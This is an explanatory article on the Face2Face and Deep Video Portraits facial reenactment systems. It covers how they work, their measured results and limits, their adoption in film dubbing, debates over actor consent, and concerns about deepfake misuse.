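# Face2Face, Deep Video Portraits and the debate over synthetic video

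## Facial reenactment and how Face2Face works

Facial reenactment uses software to alter a video of one person, the target actor, so that their expression or head movement follows that of another person, the source actor. The target actor's identity and surroundings stay the same. The source actor often performs live in front of a webcam. If the source actor raises an eyebrow and speaks a word, the target actor appears to raise an eyebrow and mouth the same word.

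A face swap does the reverse by putting one person's face onto another person's body, so the movement in the video stays and the identity changes. Researchers still make this distinction. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) separates face swaps from reenactment and adds speech-driven lip-syncing as a further category, and *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) uses much the same grouping. The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017 and first meant face swaps. People now use it for any realistic fake image, video or voice recording made with machine learning, including reenactment.

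Face2Face (2016) and Deep Video Portraits (2018), two of the best-known reenactment systems, came from Christian Theobalt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, and its partners elsewhere. Deep Video Portraits added control of the whole head. According to the institute's *Short Curriculum Vitae* of Theobalt, he led the Graphics, Vision & Video group from 2009 until March 2021, when he became director of the institute's Visual Computing and Artificial Intelligence department. Justus Thies of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg was the first author of Face2Face. His co-authors were Michael Zollhöfer and Theobalt in Saarbrücken, Marc Stamminger in Erlangen, and Matthias Nießner, who was then at Stanford. On the project page for *Face2Face*, Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2016) write that the work grew out of their medical research on how patients with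 a cleft lip and palate healed. By 2016, they mostly had in mind uses in film post-production, games and live dubbing of video calls.

Face2Face had two direct forerunners. *VDub* (Garrido, Valgaerts and colleagues, 2015) changed a film actor's mouth movements to match a dubbed soundtrack (visual dubbing), but it required the whole sequence in advance and ran far slower than real time. *Real-time Expression Transfer for Facial Reenactment* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2015) worked live, but it required a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour, pointed at each of the two actors. It therefore couldn't be used on existing footage such as YouTube clips, which have no depth data.

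A test in the depth-camera paper suggests why the depth camera could be dropped. Thies and colleagues fitted their 3D face model to the same recording with and without the depth data. Without depth, the error in the face's 3D position rose from 2.26 to 3.26 millimetres, but the misalignment with the picture barely changed, at 0.12 pixels without depth and 0.13 with it. Placing the face a millimetre too near the camera matters little if the software only has to draw it back over the same picture.

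### The face model and how the software fits it

Everything in Face2Face passes through a parametric face model, a 3D face whose form depends on a few hundred numbers. In the version of the paper that includes its appendix, Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, use 80 coefficients for the shape of the face, 80 for the colour of the skin and 76 for the expression. The face itself is a mesh of about 53,000 points and 106,000 triangles. Its shape is a plain sum:

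shape = average face + Σ αᵢ · (shape direction i) + Σ δⱼ · (expression direction j)

Each "direction" is a pattern of movement for all the points in the mesh, and its coefficient (α or δ) sets how far they move. A second sum of the same kind, with its own 80 coefficients, gives the skin colour at every point. The shape and skin directions come from a model that Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter published in 1999, built from 200 face scans. The expression directions come from two existing sets of facial expressions, one sculpted by hand and the other derived from scans.

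This sum has separate terms for identity and expression, so changing the 76 expression coefficients while keeping the 160 shape and skin coefficients fixed gives the same person a different expression. Head position and lighting also have their own parameters, so they can stay fixed too. Later methods that learn facial motion from data do not automatically produce this separation, and *PerformRecast* (2026) still focuses on separating expression from head pose.

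To find the numbers for a given video frame, the program starts from a guess, renders the face that the guess describes, compares the rendering with the frame, and adjusts the guess until the two match. Computer vision researchers call this analysis by synthesis. What counts as a match is a matter of definition, and Face2Face defines it through an "energy", a single number that falls as the fit improves:

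E = w_col·E_col + w_lan·E_lan + w_reg·E_reg

The colour term, E_col, is the average distance between the rendered and filmed colours over all visible pixels of the rendered face. The distances are not squared, so a few badly wrong pixels, caused by a reflection for example, cannot dominate the result.

E_lan is the landmark term. A separate tracker finds feature points on the face in each frame, and the term averages the squared distances between those points and the corresponding points on the model. Points detected with higher confidence get more weight.

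E_reg is the plausibility term. It divides each of the 236 coefficients by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, so a face far from the average gets a larger penalty than an ordinary one.

The weights are 1 for colour, 10 for landmarks and 0.000025 for plausibility, but they are a poor guide to importance because the three terms have different units. The colour term uses every pixel to produce a close alignment, but it has many false minima, where the fit is wrong yet any small change makes the match worse. The landmark term helps the optimiser get past these. The plausibility term keeps the optimiser from giving the face an inhuman shape to account for a shadow.

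No formula gives the lowest energy directly, so Thies and colleagues approach it through Gauss–Newton steps, each of which solves a simpler problem that approximates the original near the current guess. The method requires squared errors, so before each step the program replaces every colour distance with its square divided by its value from the previous step, a technique called "iteratively reweighted least squares". All of this runs in parallel on the graphics card, first on small versions of the image and then on larger ones. During live use the program takes eight Gauss–Newton steps per frame.

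### Fixing the target's identity

In a single frame, a wide mouth may be the person's own or the result of a smile, and a dark cheek may be skin or shade. So before reenactment starts, Face2Face fits the model to six key frames of the target video together. It finds one set of shape and skin coefficients and one set of camera parameters for all six frames, while letting expression, head position and lighting vary between them. Features that stay the same across six different expressions and angles very likely belong to the person. The computation takes about 20 seconds. Because it also recovers the camera's parameters, it works on footage from an unknown camera.

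Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, including Thies and Nießner, note in *FaceForensics++* (2019) that an operator chose the key frames for this step by hand in the original system. They automated the choice when they used Face2Face to make training data for detectors, taking the frames in which the head turns furthest to the left and to the right.

### From the source actor's face to the target's

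With both identities in place, the program tracks the source and target actors frame by frame. The simplest way to transfer an expression would be to copy the source actor's 76 expression coefficients to the target's face. The 2015 depth-camera system did roughly this, after subtracting each person's neutral expression. But people make the same expression differently, so direct copying also transfers the source actor's style.

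For each triangle in the source actor's mesh, Face2Face computes a 3×3 matrix describing how the triangle stretches and turns between the neutral face and the current expression. It then looks for the 76 target coefficients that make the target's triangles deform in the same way from the target's own neutral face. With six equations for each of 106,000 triangles, there are more than 600,000 equations in 76 unknowns. No set of coefficients satisfies all of them, so the program chooses the one with the smallest total squared error.

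The transfer is fast enough for live video because the large matrix in these equations never changes, so the program can do the slow part of the solution once, in advance. For each frame, it then solves only a system of 76 equations in 76 unknowns, and the whole transfer takes about 4 milliseconds. Working within the coefficients also means that any answer is a mixture of expressions the model already contains, so the target's face cannot tear or crumple and needs no extra smoothing.

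### The mouth and the final picture

The face model covers only skin, so it has no teeth or tongue to show when the mouth opens. Some earlier systems copied the mouth from the source actor, which gave the target someone else's teeth. VDub and the 2015 depth-camera system used a flat textured model of teeth that moved with the jaw. Face2Face instead searches the target's own footage for a mouth that fits.

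The program describes each frame of the target video by the head's rotation, the expression coefficients, the landmark positions and a summary of the image texture. For each new expression, it looks for the frame with the closest description. Comparing against every frame would be slow and would make the mouth flicker between near-equal candidates, so the program sorts the frames into ten clusters beforehand and compares the new expression with one representative of each.

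Switching directly to the best-matching mouth image could still cause a visible jump, so the program picks a frame from the footage that resembles both that image and the last mouth image it used. It aligns this frame with the last image and blends the two. It also corrects the brightness for the lighting in the current frame.

In the last step, the program blends three layers with soft transitions: the original video frame, the retrieved mouth, and the target's face rendered with the new expression under the estimated lighting. The hair, clothes and room come from the original video.

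### Speed

Thies and colleagues timed each stage on three videos. For the first, the average times per frame were:

| Stage | Runs on | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark tracking | main processor | 5.97 ms |
| Mouth retrieval | main processor | 1.90 ms |
| Fitting the face model | graphics card | 22.06 ms |
| Expression transfer | graphics card | 3.98 ms |
| Rendering and blending | graphics card | 10.19 ms |

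The processor and the graphics card work at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the frame rate. The three stages on the graphics card take a total of 36.23 milliseconds per frame, or 27.6 frames a second. Fitting the model takes about three fifths of that time. The other two videos ran at 28.1 and 28.4 frames a second. The system ran on a desktop PC with an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. The source camera was an ordinary Logitech webcam recording 30 frames a second, so the software nearly kept up. The webcam and its connections added a delay of about three frames, or a tenth of a second.

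Face2Face was the first system to reenact faces live from ordinary colour video. Speed became a problem again when researchers turned to diffusion models, neural networks that produce an image by removing noise in repeated steps. Li, Pun and colleagues (2025) present real-time operation as the main advance of *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming*, which they report runs 7 to 22 times as fast as earlier diffusion-based systems.

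### How good the results were

The stated aim of Face2Face was to alter a video so that it would be "virtually impossible to notice the manipulations". The paper reports one numerical test of the finished video, a self-reenactment in which a person's own movements drive their own video, so the output can be compared with the true frames. The video had 2,186 frames, and the program could take mouth images only from the first half. Details in the output had shifted from their true positions by a mean of 0.33 pixels in the first half and 0.42 pixels in the second.

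The second figure is the fairer one, because in the first half the program could find the exact mouth it was trying to reproduce. An error of less than half a pixel is small, but the test covers only one person in one video. It also leaves out the hardest part, transferring an expression to a different face, because the source and target are the same person. Measuring displacement would miss some faults that a viewer might see at once, such as skin that looks slightly too smooth.

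The remaining comparisons are mostly side-by-side still images, which the authors judge by eye. They find that their face tracking fits the edge of the face more closely than a slower 2014 method, is slightly more accurate than a real-time 2014 method, and is similar to two systems with depth cameras. On reenactment, they call both VDub and Face2Face highly realistic but say that VDub's artificial teeth make some frames less convincing. They rate the 2015 depth-camera system as similar in speed and visual quality, apart from unwanted changes in the look of the mouth. Two older systems, from 2011 and 2014, failed to preserve the target's identity when source and target were different people. These judgements come from the people who built Face2Face, though they may well be right and anyone can check them against the demonstration videos.

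Face2Face has no study of viewers, which is a real gap because the paper makes a claim about what people can notice. The group had already run such a study for VDub, when Garrido and colleagues asked 45 people to rate their altered videos against traditional dubbing on a scale from 0 to 5. Traditional dubbing scored higher, with 3.2 against 2.7.

Three years later, in an early version of their study, Rössler and colleagues showed single images to 143 participants, mostly computer science students, for two to six seconds each and asked whether they were real or fake. Half were real, and the rest were made with Face2Face and two face-swapping programs. Participants were right 71% of the time on lightly compressed images and 61% on heavily compressed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The Face2Face images were particularly hard to spot, which the researchers attributed to how little reenactment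 changes the picture. This supports the original claim better than anything in the 2016 paper does, though only for stills. A still image hides any flicker or bad timing in the mouth, and the researchers had screened the clips for unobstructed faces looking nearly straight at the camera.

### Limits

That screening was necessary because Face2Face fails in predictable ways. Its lighting model assumes matte skin and soft, distant light, so hard shadows and shiny highlights can leave visible errors. Long hair and beards cover parts of the face that the program needs to track. Rössler and colleagues found that tracking goes wrong once the head turns more than 45 degrees and fails on faces in profile. Face2Face also omits fine wrinkles that come and go with an expression, because 76 coefficients are too few to describe them.

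The mouth images come from the target clip, so if the clip is very short or the person barely moves, there are too few to choose from and the mouth visibly jumps between them. Still, the method doesn't need much footage. The three target clips that Thies and colleagues timed had between 286 and 431 frames, or 10 to 14 seconds at 30 frames a second. Their YouTube targets included a speech by Barack Obama, an interview with Donald Trump and a New Year's address by Vladimir Putin. The demonstration video drew wide press coverage.

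Face2Face also keeps the target's head movements from the original recording when it changes their expression, however the source actor's head moves. If the target shook their head while saying no, they will still be shaking it when the source actor makes them say yes.

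## Deep Video Portraits and control of the whole head

Two years after Face2Face, *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018) transferred the source actor's head position, head rotation, gaze and blinking to the target along with the expression, so it could remove a head shake from the target's video. Its ten authors included Thies, Zollhöfer, Nießner and Theobalt from the Face2Face team, and Pablo Garrido, the first author of VDub.

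When a head turns, the hair and neck in the original frame no longer fit it, and background that the head had hidden comes into view. Face2Face avoided these problems by leaving the head where it was. Deep Video Portraits moves the head, so it discards the original frame and uses a neural network to draw the whole picture, including the hair, shoulders and background.

### From the tracked face to the network's input

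The first stage is close to Face2Face. The program fits a parametric face model to every frame of both videos, with 261 numbers per frame: 80 for face shape, 80 for skin colour, 64 for expression, 27 for lighting, 6 for the head's position and rotation, and 4 for the direction of the eyes. Unlike the Face2Face model, the new model can close its eyelids. The program estimates identity from the first frame alone and holds it fixed.

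To transfer a performance, the program measures how far the source actor's pose, expression and gaze have moved from a neutral frame, and applies the same changes to the target's numbers. This is simpler than Face2Face's triangle-by-triangle transfer and closer to what the 2015 depth-camera system did. Because the source actor may move more than the target ever did on film, Kim and colleagues halved the head movement in one test with Barack Obama as the target.

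The program then renders three images of the target's face model in its new position. The first is an ordinary colour rendering under the target's own lighting. The second, the correspondence map, gives each point on the face its own fixed colour, so the network can match each pixel to a part of the face. The third shows only the whites of the eyes, with the pupils as blue circles, to indicate gaze and blinks.

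For every frame it draws, the network receives these three images for that frame and each of the ten before it. Each image has three colour channels, so the input has 3 × 3 × 11 = 99 channels. The earlier frames show the network how the head has been moving.

### The conditional GAN

The network is the generator in a conditional GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. It turns the 99-channel input into a picture. The second network, the discriminator, receives the same input together with either the generator's picture or the true video frame, and estimates the probability that the picture is real. Because it has the input, it can reject a convincing picture of the target whose head points the wrong way.

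The generator's encoder halves the width and height of the image eight times, reducing a 256×256 frame to a single point with 512 values. A decoder then doubles both dimensions eight times to build the new picture. Direct links between encoder and decoder layers of the same size preserve fine detail that would otherwise be lost.

Training looks for the generator T that solves

T* = arg min_T max_D [ E_cGAN(T, D) + 100 · E_ℓ1(T) ]

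where the first part, the adversarial loss, is

E_cGAN(T, D) = average of log D(X, Y) + average of log(1 − D(X, T(X)))

Here X is the input, Y the true frame, T(X) the generator's picture and D the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely a picture is to be real. The discriminator is trained to make the sum large by scoring true frames near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator is trained to make the sum small by producing pictures that the discriminator scores as real. On the project page, Kim and colleagues say the desired balance is for the discriminator to win only half the time.

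The second part, the ℓ1 loss, adds up the absolute differences between the generated picture and the true frame, pixel by pixel. It ties the output to how the target looked at that moment, whereas any realistic picture that suited the input could satisfy the adversarial loss alone. But if the network can't predict exactly where a strand of hair should fall, a blurred compromise often gives the lowest expected ℓ1 loss. The discriminator learns to recognise blur, so the adversarial loss pushes the generator away from it.

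The program tracks the target's video, renders the three images for each frame, and trains the network to reproduce the original frame from them. The source actor's movements are used only after training. The network can handle them because the renderings still show the target's face, whoever supplies the motion. It also learns effects that nobody modelled, such as a shadow on the wall that moves with the head in one example. But each network works for only one person in front of one static background, and a new target requires training from scratch.

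### Footage, time and speed

About 2,000 frames, or roughly a minute of video, are enough to train the network, which was a small amount for the time. Kim and colleagues compared their system with a 2017 system by Supasorn Suwajanakorn and colleagues that generated Obama's mouth movements from audio. The earlier system had trained on 17 hours of footage, while Deep Video Portraits used 1.3 minutes for the comparison. In a separate test with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 frames, the largest set gave the best results, and small sets reduced quality most outside the face.

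Training on one Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card took 10 hours for 256×256-pixel video, 42 hours for 512×512 and 110 hours for 1024×1024. The researchers used the smallest size for most of their results.

Once trained, the system is too slow for live use. Tracking the source actor takes 250 milliseconds per frame, and drawing the picture at the smallest size takes another 65, so the system produces about three frames a second if the steps run one after the other. Face2Face ran at almost 28 frames a second. An editor in which the user sets the pose and expression by hand runs at about nine.

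### Measured errors

Kim and colleagues tested the network numerically by training it on the first two thirds of a video and having it recreate the last third from the person's own movements. They measured the distance between true and generated colours at each pixel, with red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 255. The mean error was 2.88 for a video of Vladimir Putin, 4.46 for Obama and 4.76 for Theresa May. These errors are around 1% or less of the largest possible distance, which is about 442.

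The average errors make the system look somewhat more accurate than it is, because much of each frame is a background that never changes. Errors were low in the face, where the network had a rendering to follow, and higher in the upper body, which it had to infer without one. A misplaced shoulder can still look natural, though, so a high error there may not bother viewers.

Giving the network 11 frames instead of only the current one reduced the mean error from 4.9 to 4.5 for Obama and from 5.3 to 4.8 for May. The researchers found a larger benefit in the steadiness of the video, which an error averaged over separate frames barely measures.

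### What viewers thought

Deep Video Portraits included viewer studies, which Face2Face lacked. Kim and colleagues recruited 135 people for one web survey and 69 for another, mostly from North America and Europe. Participants watched real and synthetic five-second clips in random order, seeing each clip once. They rated how much they agreed that each clip looked real on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two ratings as "real".

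In the larger study, the synthetic clips of public figures were self-reenactments. The shares of "real" ratings were:

| Person and clip size | Real clip | Synthetic clip |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 256×256 | 81% | 43% |
| Putin, 256×256 | 78% | 65% |
| Elizabeth II, 256×256 | 80% | 42% |
| Obama, 512×512 | 91% | 44% |
| Putin, 512×512 | 72% | 63% |
| Elizabeth II, 512×512 | 89% | 51% |

The researchers suggest that viewers judged well-known people such as Obama more harshly than unknown actors. Putin's scores, the best in the study, don't fit that explanation well.

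In the smaller study, the system transferred one Obama speech onto a video of another. Viewers rated the result real 50% of the time when the whole head followed the new speech, but 38% when only the expression did. Kim and colleagues think this may be because head and face stay synchronized when both come from the same performance. If so, Face2Face's fixed head movements would have made it less realistic as well as less flexible. The 2017 audio-driven system did better than either version, at 64%.

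Across both studies, viewers rated synthetic clips as real 47% of the time and genuine clips as real 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that their results "already fool about 60% of the participants". They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches the ratio between the two rates (47 divided by 80 is 0.59), rather than the 47% of ratings that accepted a synthetic clip as real.

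The reason to divide by 80 is that some participants were suspicious of everything. But even if everyone who doubted the real clips also doubted the synthetic ones, 59% would be the share fooled among the more trusting viewers, not among all participants. Also, not everyone who withheld a "real" rating had spotted a fake. For the small clips in the larger study, 34% of ratings disagreed that the synthetic video looked real and 15% were undecided.

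The test conditions made fakes harder to spot in some ways and easier in others. A 256×256 clip has about one thirtieth as many pixels as a full high-definition frame, which hides faults in teeth and hair. Five seconds also leave little time to find them. But participants knew from the question to expect fakes, and they failed to rate even genuine clips as real a fifth of the time. Someone scrolling through a news feed would probably be less careful.

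The studies also left out the system's most ambitious use, making one person's head follow another person's movements. Kim and colleagues wanted the real and synthetic clips to contain the same kinds of motion, so that an odd gesture wouldn't give a fake away. This made the studies a fair test of picture quality, but the results are little help in judging whether a politician who moves like someone else would look convincing. Kim and colleagues call the edits "hard to detect" in the abstract, but further down the project page they write that artifacts make "most forgeries easy to spot".

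The evidence is better for dubbing, where one person's expressions did drive another's face. Kim and colleagues reused six clips of two German-speaking actors from the VDub project, along with its recordings of an English dubbing actor. Viewers rated the new versions as real 51% of the time, compared with 21% for VDub's. In direct comparison, 57% of participants gave Deep Video Portraits the higher rating and 32% rated the two equally. The study did not include traditional dubbing, which viewers had preferred to VDub in 2015.

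### Where the method fails

The network does well only with poses and expressions similar to those in its training video. If the head turns much further than it did in that video, the picture breaks up, mostly outside the face. The program tracks only the face and the network fills in the rest, so the user can't control the hair, the torso or the background. The low resolution also makes it hard to keep individual teeth steady from frame to frame.

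In *Lip-syncing thanks to artificial intelligence*, a Max Planck Society press release on the 2018 paper, the researchers presented the method as a concept that nobody had yet put into practice. They expected it to help with dubbing, changing an actor's pose after a shoot, and video calls, where it could make people appear to look at each other instead of at their screens.

### From the laboratory to the cinema

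Dubbing was the use that caught on. The British director Scott Mann recalls in TNW's *Inside the AI startup refining Hollywood* (2025) that he was "horrified" by a foreign-language version of *Heist*, a thriller he had made with Robert De Niro. Translators usually rewrite a script to fit the original mouth movements, which changes what the characters say. Mann came across Deep Video Portraits, contacted the researchers, and worked with them on a test that made De Niro's character speak German. In 2018 he founded Flawless AI with the technology entrepreneur Nick Lynes.

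The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry* adds that Theobalt met Mann at SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference where the paper appeared, and that the decision to found the company came at a later meeting in Saarbrücken. Theobalt has worked closely with Flawless from the start, and two of its lead scientists are his former doctoral students.

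An early commercial use was replacing swearing in a film rather than translating it. Mann's thriller *Fall* (2022) contained 36 uses of a swear word, too many for the PG-13 rating that its US distributor wanted. The cast recorded milder lines, and the software built 3D models of their faces and changed their mouths to match. Mann kept one of the 36 uses, and the film was rated PG-13.

*Watch the Skies* followed in US cinemas on 9 May 2025. It is the English version of *UFO Sweden*, a Swedish science-fiction film from 2022, and the institute calls it the first feature film to go through this process from beginning to end. The original cast recorded their lines again in English, and Flawless's TrueSync software altered their lips. The release was small, at 110 cinemas according to What to Watch's *Could a Swedish sci-fi movie's AI technology change foreign language movies forever?*

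At the time of that release, the institute named the German film *The Light* as one of several planned for the US. A year later, Flawless (2026) still listed it as forthcoming, along with *Tatami* and *Smugglers*.

Amazon, a much larger company, has since taken up visual dubbing. In September 2026, it added versions of the German series *Maxton Hall* to Prime Video in which the actors' lips match an English soundtrack recorded by people, and it plans to do the same for more titles. According to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026), Amazon did not explain which AI systems it uses or how much of the work they do, so it is unknown whether they draw on the Saarbrücken research.

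Theobalt's department has moved from video portraits to 3D avatars. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Speech-to-Expression* (2025) describes a head avatar that needs only a voice recording to drive it, not a filmed source actor. The researchers first trained a general model on videos of many people to separate a person's appearance from their expressions, much as the parametric face model does. A second network then turns speech into expressions, including eyebrow movements and shifts of gaze. Flawless collaborated on the work, and Hyeongwoo Kim, the first author of Deep Video Portraits, co-wrote the paper. A second project, with Google, produced full-body avatars, but it requires filming each person first with more than a hundred cameras.

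### Actors, critics and consent

The American Translators Association's *When AI Doesn't Replace Jobs* (2025) presents *Watch the Skies* as a case in which AI did not replace people's work. That claim is more plausible for translators than for dubbing actors, since the Swedish cast voiced the English version themselves. A witness from a film-technology company described a product that matches lips to a foreign language to a UK parliamentary committee as "killing dubbing and subtitling".

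Before the film's release, the critic Michael Balderston asked in What to Watch whether the altered performance still belonged to the actors, who had not been speaking English on set. He also worried that studios might stop offering films in their original languages. According to Stuff, Amazon has kept the original version of *Maxton Hall* available. Stuff's reviewer found the altered lips "surprisingly accurate" but had some reservations.

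The film scholar Christopher Holliday warned in King's College London's *AI technology could threaten actors' control over own likeness* (2024) that without regulation, tools like TrueSync could lead to actors appearing in work they had never agreed to and were not paid for.

Flawless's answer is a consent system called the Artistic Rights Treasury, which sends altered shots to the performer or their agent for approval. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, praised the company's approach in Flawless's May 2026 press release. Flawless promises on its website that performers "review and approve every AI-assisted change before anything ships", but its instructions, *The Artistic Rights Treasury (A.R.T.)*, allow exceptions. A customer can bypass the system for a translation if the actor has signed a dubbing agreement or given comprehensive consent, so the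 actor may never review the individual shots. Flawless trusts customers to use this bypass in good faith. Production staff can also override a consent decision, but the system records the override.

Until recently, union rules required even less. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required informed consent for many digital changes to a performance, but a Production Guild summary lists an exception for adjusting an actor's lips, face, body or voice for a foreign language. The union explains in its *FAQs on AI* that its earlier contracts already permitted dubbing and that the exception kept those terms.

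The union's 2026 contract reverses this. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers will need a performer's consent to dub a performance into another language with a digital replica. Members approved the contract with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. The new rule applies only to productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. For earlier productions, the union contract still lets studios change an actor's mouth for a foreign release without the actor's consent.

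## The fear of misuse and what the authors said

In March 2016, the Face2Face team released a video in which people at a webcam controlled the faces of George W. Bush, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. Within days, journalists were writing about faked speeches. The security news site Naked Security, in *How to get a politician to say just what you want*, repeated a line from Wired's British edition that "you can make anyone say anything". This was a slight exaggeration, because Face2Face changes only the picture. Naked Security noted that a forger would still need an actor who sounded at least a bit like the victim.

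That obstacle looked unlikely to last. In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an audio editor that could make a recorded voice speak words the user had typed. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported on Face2Face three months later, and FuJo, an Irish media research institute, warned in *Facial Manipulation Technology* (2017) that the two technologies together had major implications for the credibility of video evidence. The Face2Face team was also showing its system as entertainment. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists a demonstration on the American comedy show *Jimmy Kimmel Live* in July 2016.

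Deepfakes appeared in late 2017, when Reddit users began putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. The Register's *Uh oh! Here's yet more AI that creates creepy fake talking heads* (2018) described the results as mostly bad, with mismatched eyebrows and twitchy movements that let viewers spot the fakes in seconds. Deep Video Portraits followed in May 2018, and reporters treated it as the point when fake videos became good enough to justify the fear. Gizmodo's headline was *Deepfake videos are getting impossibly good*. In Science News' *A new computer program generates eerily realistic fake videos* (2018), the Princeton computer scientist Adam Finkelstein, who was not involved in the work, called the forgeries "astonishingly realistic".

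By October 2018, Nießner and Thies had demonstrated Face2Face live to the European Commission at a Brussels conference on protecting the 2019 European elections from outside interference (Nießner and Thies, 2018, *EU Commission*).

### How the authors' statements changed

The group knew early on that viewers might not notice this kind of editing. Their 2015 paper on the depth-camera system listed live manipulation of faces among its possible applications, "while making it challenging to detect that the video input is spoofed". Naked Security called the remark understated. The 2016 paper by Thies and colleagues does not discuss misuse, although the method was meant to make the changes almost impossible to notice.

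The 2016 demonstration was accompanied by a defensive note on the website of Thies's university, FAU in Erlangen. In it, the team called the video "purely research-focused", pointed out that film studios had used computer-generated images for over 30 years, and said it was also working on ways to detect edits. It did not describe what misuse might look like.

Thies was more direct in a May 2016 interview with FAU's press office, *Researchers present facial manipulation software*. He agreed that the risk of manipulation was high, but said good tools for editing photos and videos had long existed. He hoped the paper and the YouTube video would make people more aware of the problem, and he announced a doctoral project on exposing fake videos.

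Deep Video Portraits addresses misuse in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on technical limitations. Kim and colleagues wrote that putting advanced video editing in many people's hands "calls for additional care in ensuring verifiable video authenticity", for instance through invisible watermarks. They introduced the sentence with the words "not being a limitation". Thies told The Register that the team had published partly because of the ethical implications, since people needed to know what was possible.

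In a much longer statement on the project page, Kim and colleagues say it is their duty as researchers to discuss both the uses and the potential misuse of a new technology. Most of the statement covers film production, video calls and detection. The paragraph on misuse is five sentences long. Its only example is a video changed in a way that is "disrespectful to the person", although the pornographic deepfakes on Reddit had been in the news for months by then.

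A shortened version of the Face2Face paper, published in 2019, included a section on misuse. The authors warned that someone could combine their system with a voice impersonator or a synthetic voice to defame people or spread fake news. Journalists had made much the same point three years earlier. By 2021, Thies was using stronger language, saying in Cyber Valley's *Making the virtual world even more realistic* that a fake speech by a head of state could cause confusion and "even undermine a society".

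Theobalt put his name to the joint statements, but the individual comments on misuse in 2016 and 2018 came from Thies and Michael Zollhöfer. In the press release for Deep Video Portraits, Theobalt spoke about dubbing and Zollhöfer about forgeries. Theobalt did address misuse in a 2025 article about his department's lifelike 3D avatars in Max Planck Research, the Max Planck Society's magazine. He said his doctoral researchers attend ethics classes to learn to handle the technology responsibly because of the risk of deepfakes. His colleague Marc Habermann was blunter, saying that work that once needed a 40-person effects team "could soon happen on someone's living room couch". The classes may well influence what the institute's researchers build and publish, but they do not reach people using the technology at home.

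### The comparison with film studios

The 2016 note, the 2018 project page and the 2019 paper all mention the films *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* as examples of computer-generated images that audiences fail to notice. The point is true, and it rebuts the belief that video had been trustworthy until 2016.

The claim that the technology is nothing new is much less reassuring about misuse. On the Deep Video Portraits project page, Kim and colleagues write that even a short synthetic clip used to cost millions and take trained artists months. High cost had kept convincing forgeries out of most people's reach, and the research aimed to remove it. The same page describes the new methods as accessible to "a broader non-expert audience". The 2019 version of the Face2Face paper calls the system a "game changer" because people without expert knowledge could use it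 on an ordinary PC. At least for forgery, that description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology was nothing new.

Film also differs from forgery in what the actor and the audience know. Brad Pitt took the lead role in *Benjamin Button* knowing what the studio would do to his face, and the audience knew it was watching fiction. A politician in a forged speech did not know it was being made, and its viewers do not know it is fake.

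The "game changer" label was somewhat premature. Using Data's *Breaking [the] news* (2019) quotes the journalist Nick Bilton, who on the radio programme *Radiolab* compared using Face2Face to shooting a video on a phone. That describes the operator's experience fairly, but only if the operator already has the program and a powerful graphics card. In September 2019, a journalist at an MIT conference interviewed a live fake of Putin, made by laying a computer-generated mask over a performer's face. The mask stopped at the forehead, so the fake Putin had a full head of hair. According to Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019), most deepfakes at the time were prerecorded and took considerable time and fine-tuning.

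Thies later described the effect of his research in nearly the opposite way. He told Cyber Valley that his work "raises the bar", making it harder for just anyone to pass off a fake video undetected. He meant that studying how to make fakes helps researchers detect them. The same research therefore makes fakes easier to produce but may also make it harder to get away with using them. Whether the public benefits depends on how well the detectors work.

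### Do demonstrations teach people to doubt?

The authors' other main argument was that their videos would make people think more critically about what they watch. Zollhöfer compared video with photography in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *AI could make dodgy lip sync dubbing a thing of the past* (2018). He said magazines had retouched photos for so long that most people had learned to take them "with a pinch of salt". Kyle Olszewski, a University of Southern California computer scientist who was not one of the authors, made a similar case to Science News. He said researchers who publish such methods are "getting ahead of the curve" because people then know which manipulations are possible.

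An objection appeared almost at once in the reader comments under Naked Security's article on Face2Face. One reader wrote that once everybody knows video is untrustworthy, anyone who regrets saying something on camera has "an iron-clad alibi". The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron later used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain when they escape responsibility for what they really said or did by calling genuine footage fake. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. If they are right, the awareness that the authors hoped to create also helps dishonest people.

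An example from Thies's FAU interview fits this objection rather well. To show that skilful video editing was not new, he mentioned a clip by the German satirist Jan Böhmermann about Yanis Varoufakis, then Greece's finance minister. In 2015, a German talk show broadcast footage of Varoufakis raising his middle finger while talking about Germany. Varoufakis said that someone had doctored it, and Böhmermann then released a video in which he pretended to have done so. The gesture was real, but Böhmermann was able to create confusion without facial reenactment because his audience found a forgery plausible.

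The smaller viewer study for Deep Video Portraits also suggests that telling people to be suspicious makes them doubt real videos as well as fake ones. Kim and colleagues included two real Obama speeches. Participants, who were expecting fakes, rated one real 86% of the time and the other only 70%, not far above the 64% for the fake from the 2017 audio-driven system. This is only indirect evidence for the liar's dividend, because doubting how a clip looks is different from believing a politician's denial.

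The authors asked people to be critical "especially if there is no proof of origin", a condition that critics can easily miss. If genuine videos carried reliable proof of where they came from, viewers could limit their doubts to videos without it, and a liar would find it harder to dismiss a real recording. But ordinary footage carried no such proof in 2016 or 2018, so the advice gave viewers a reason to doubt nearly everything and little help in deciding what to believe.

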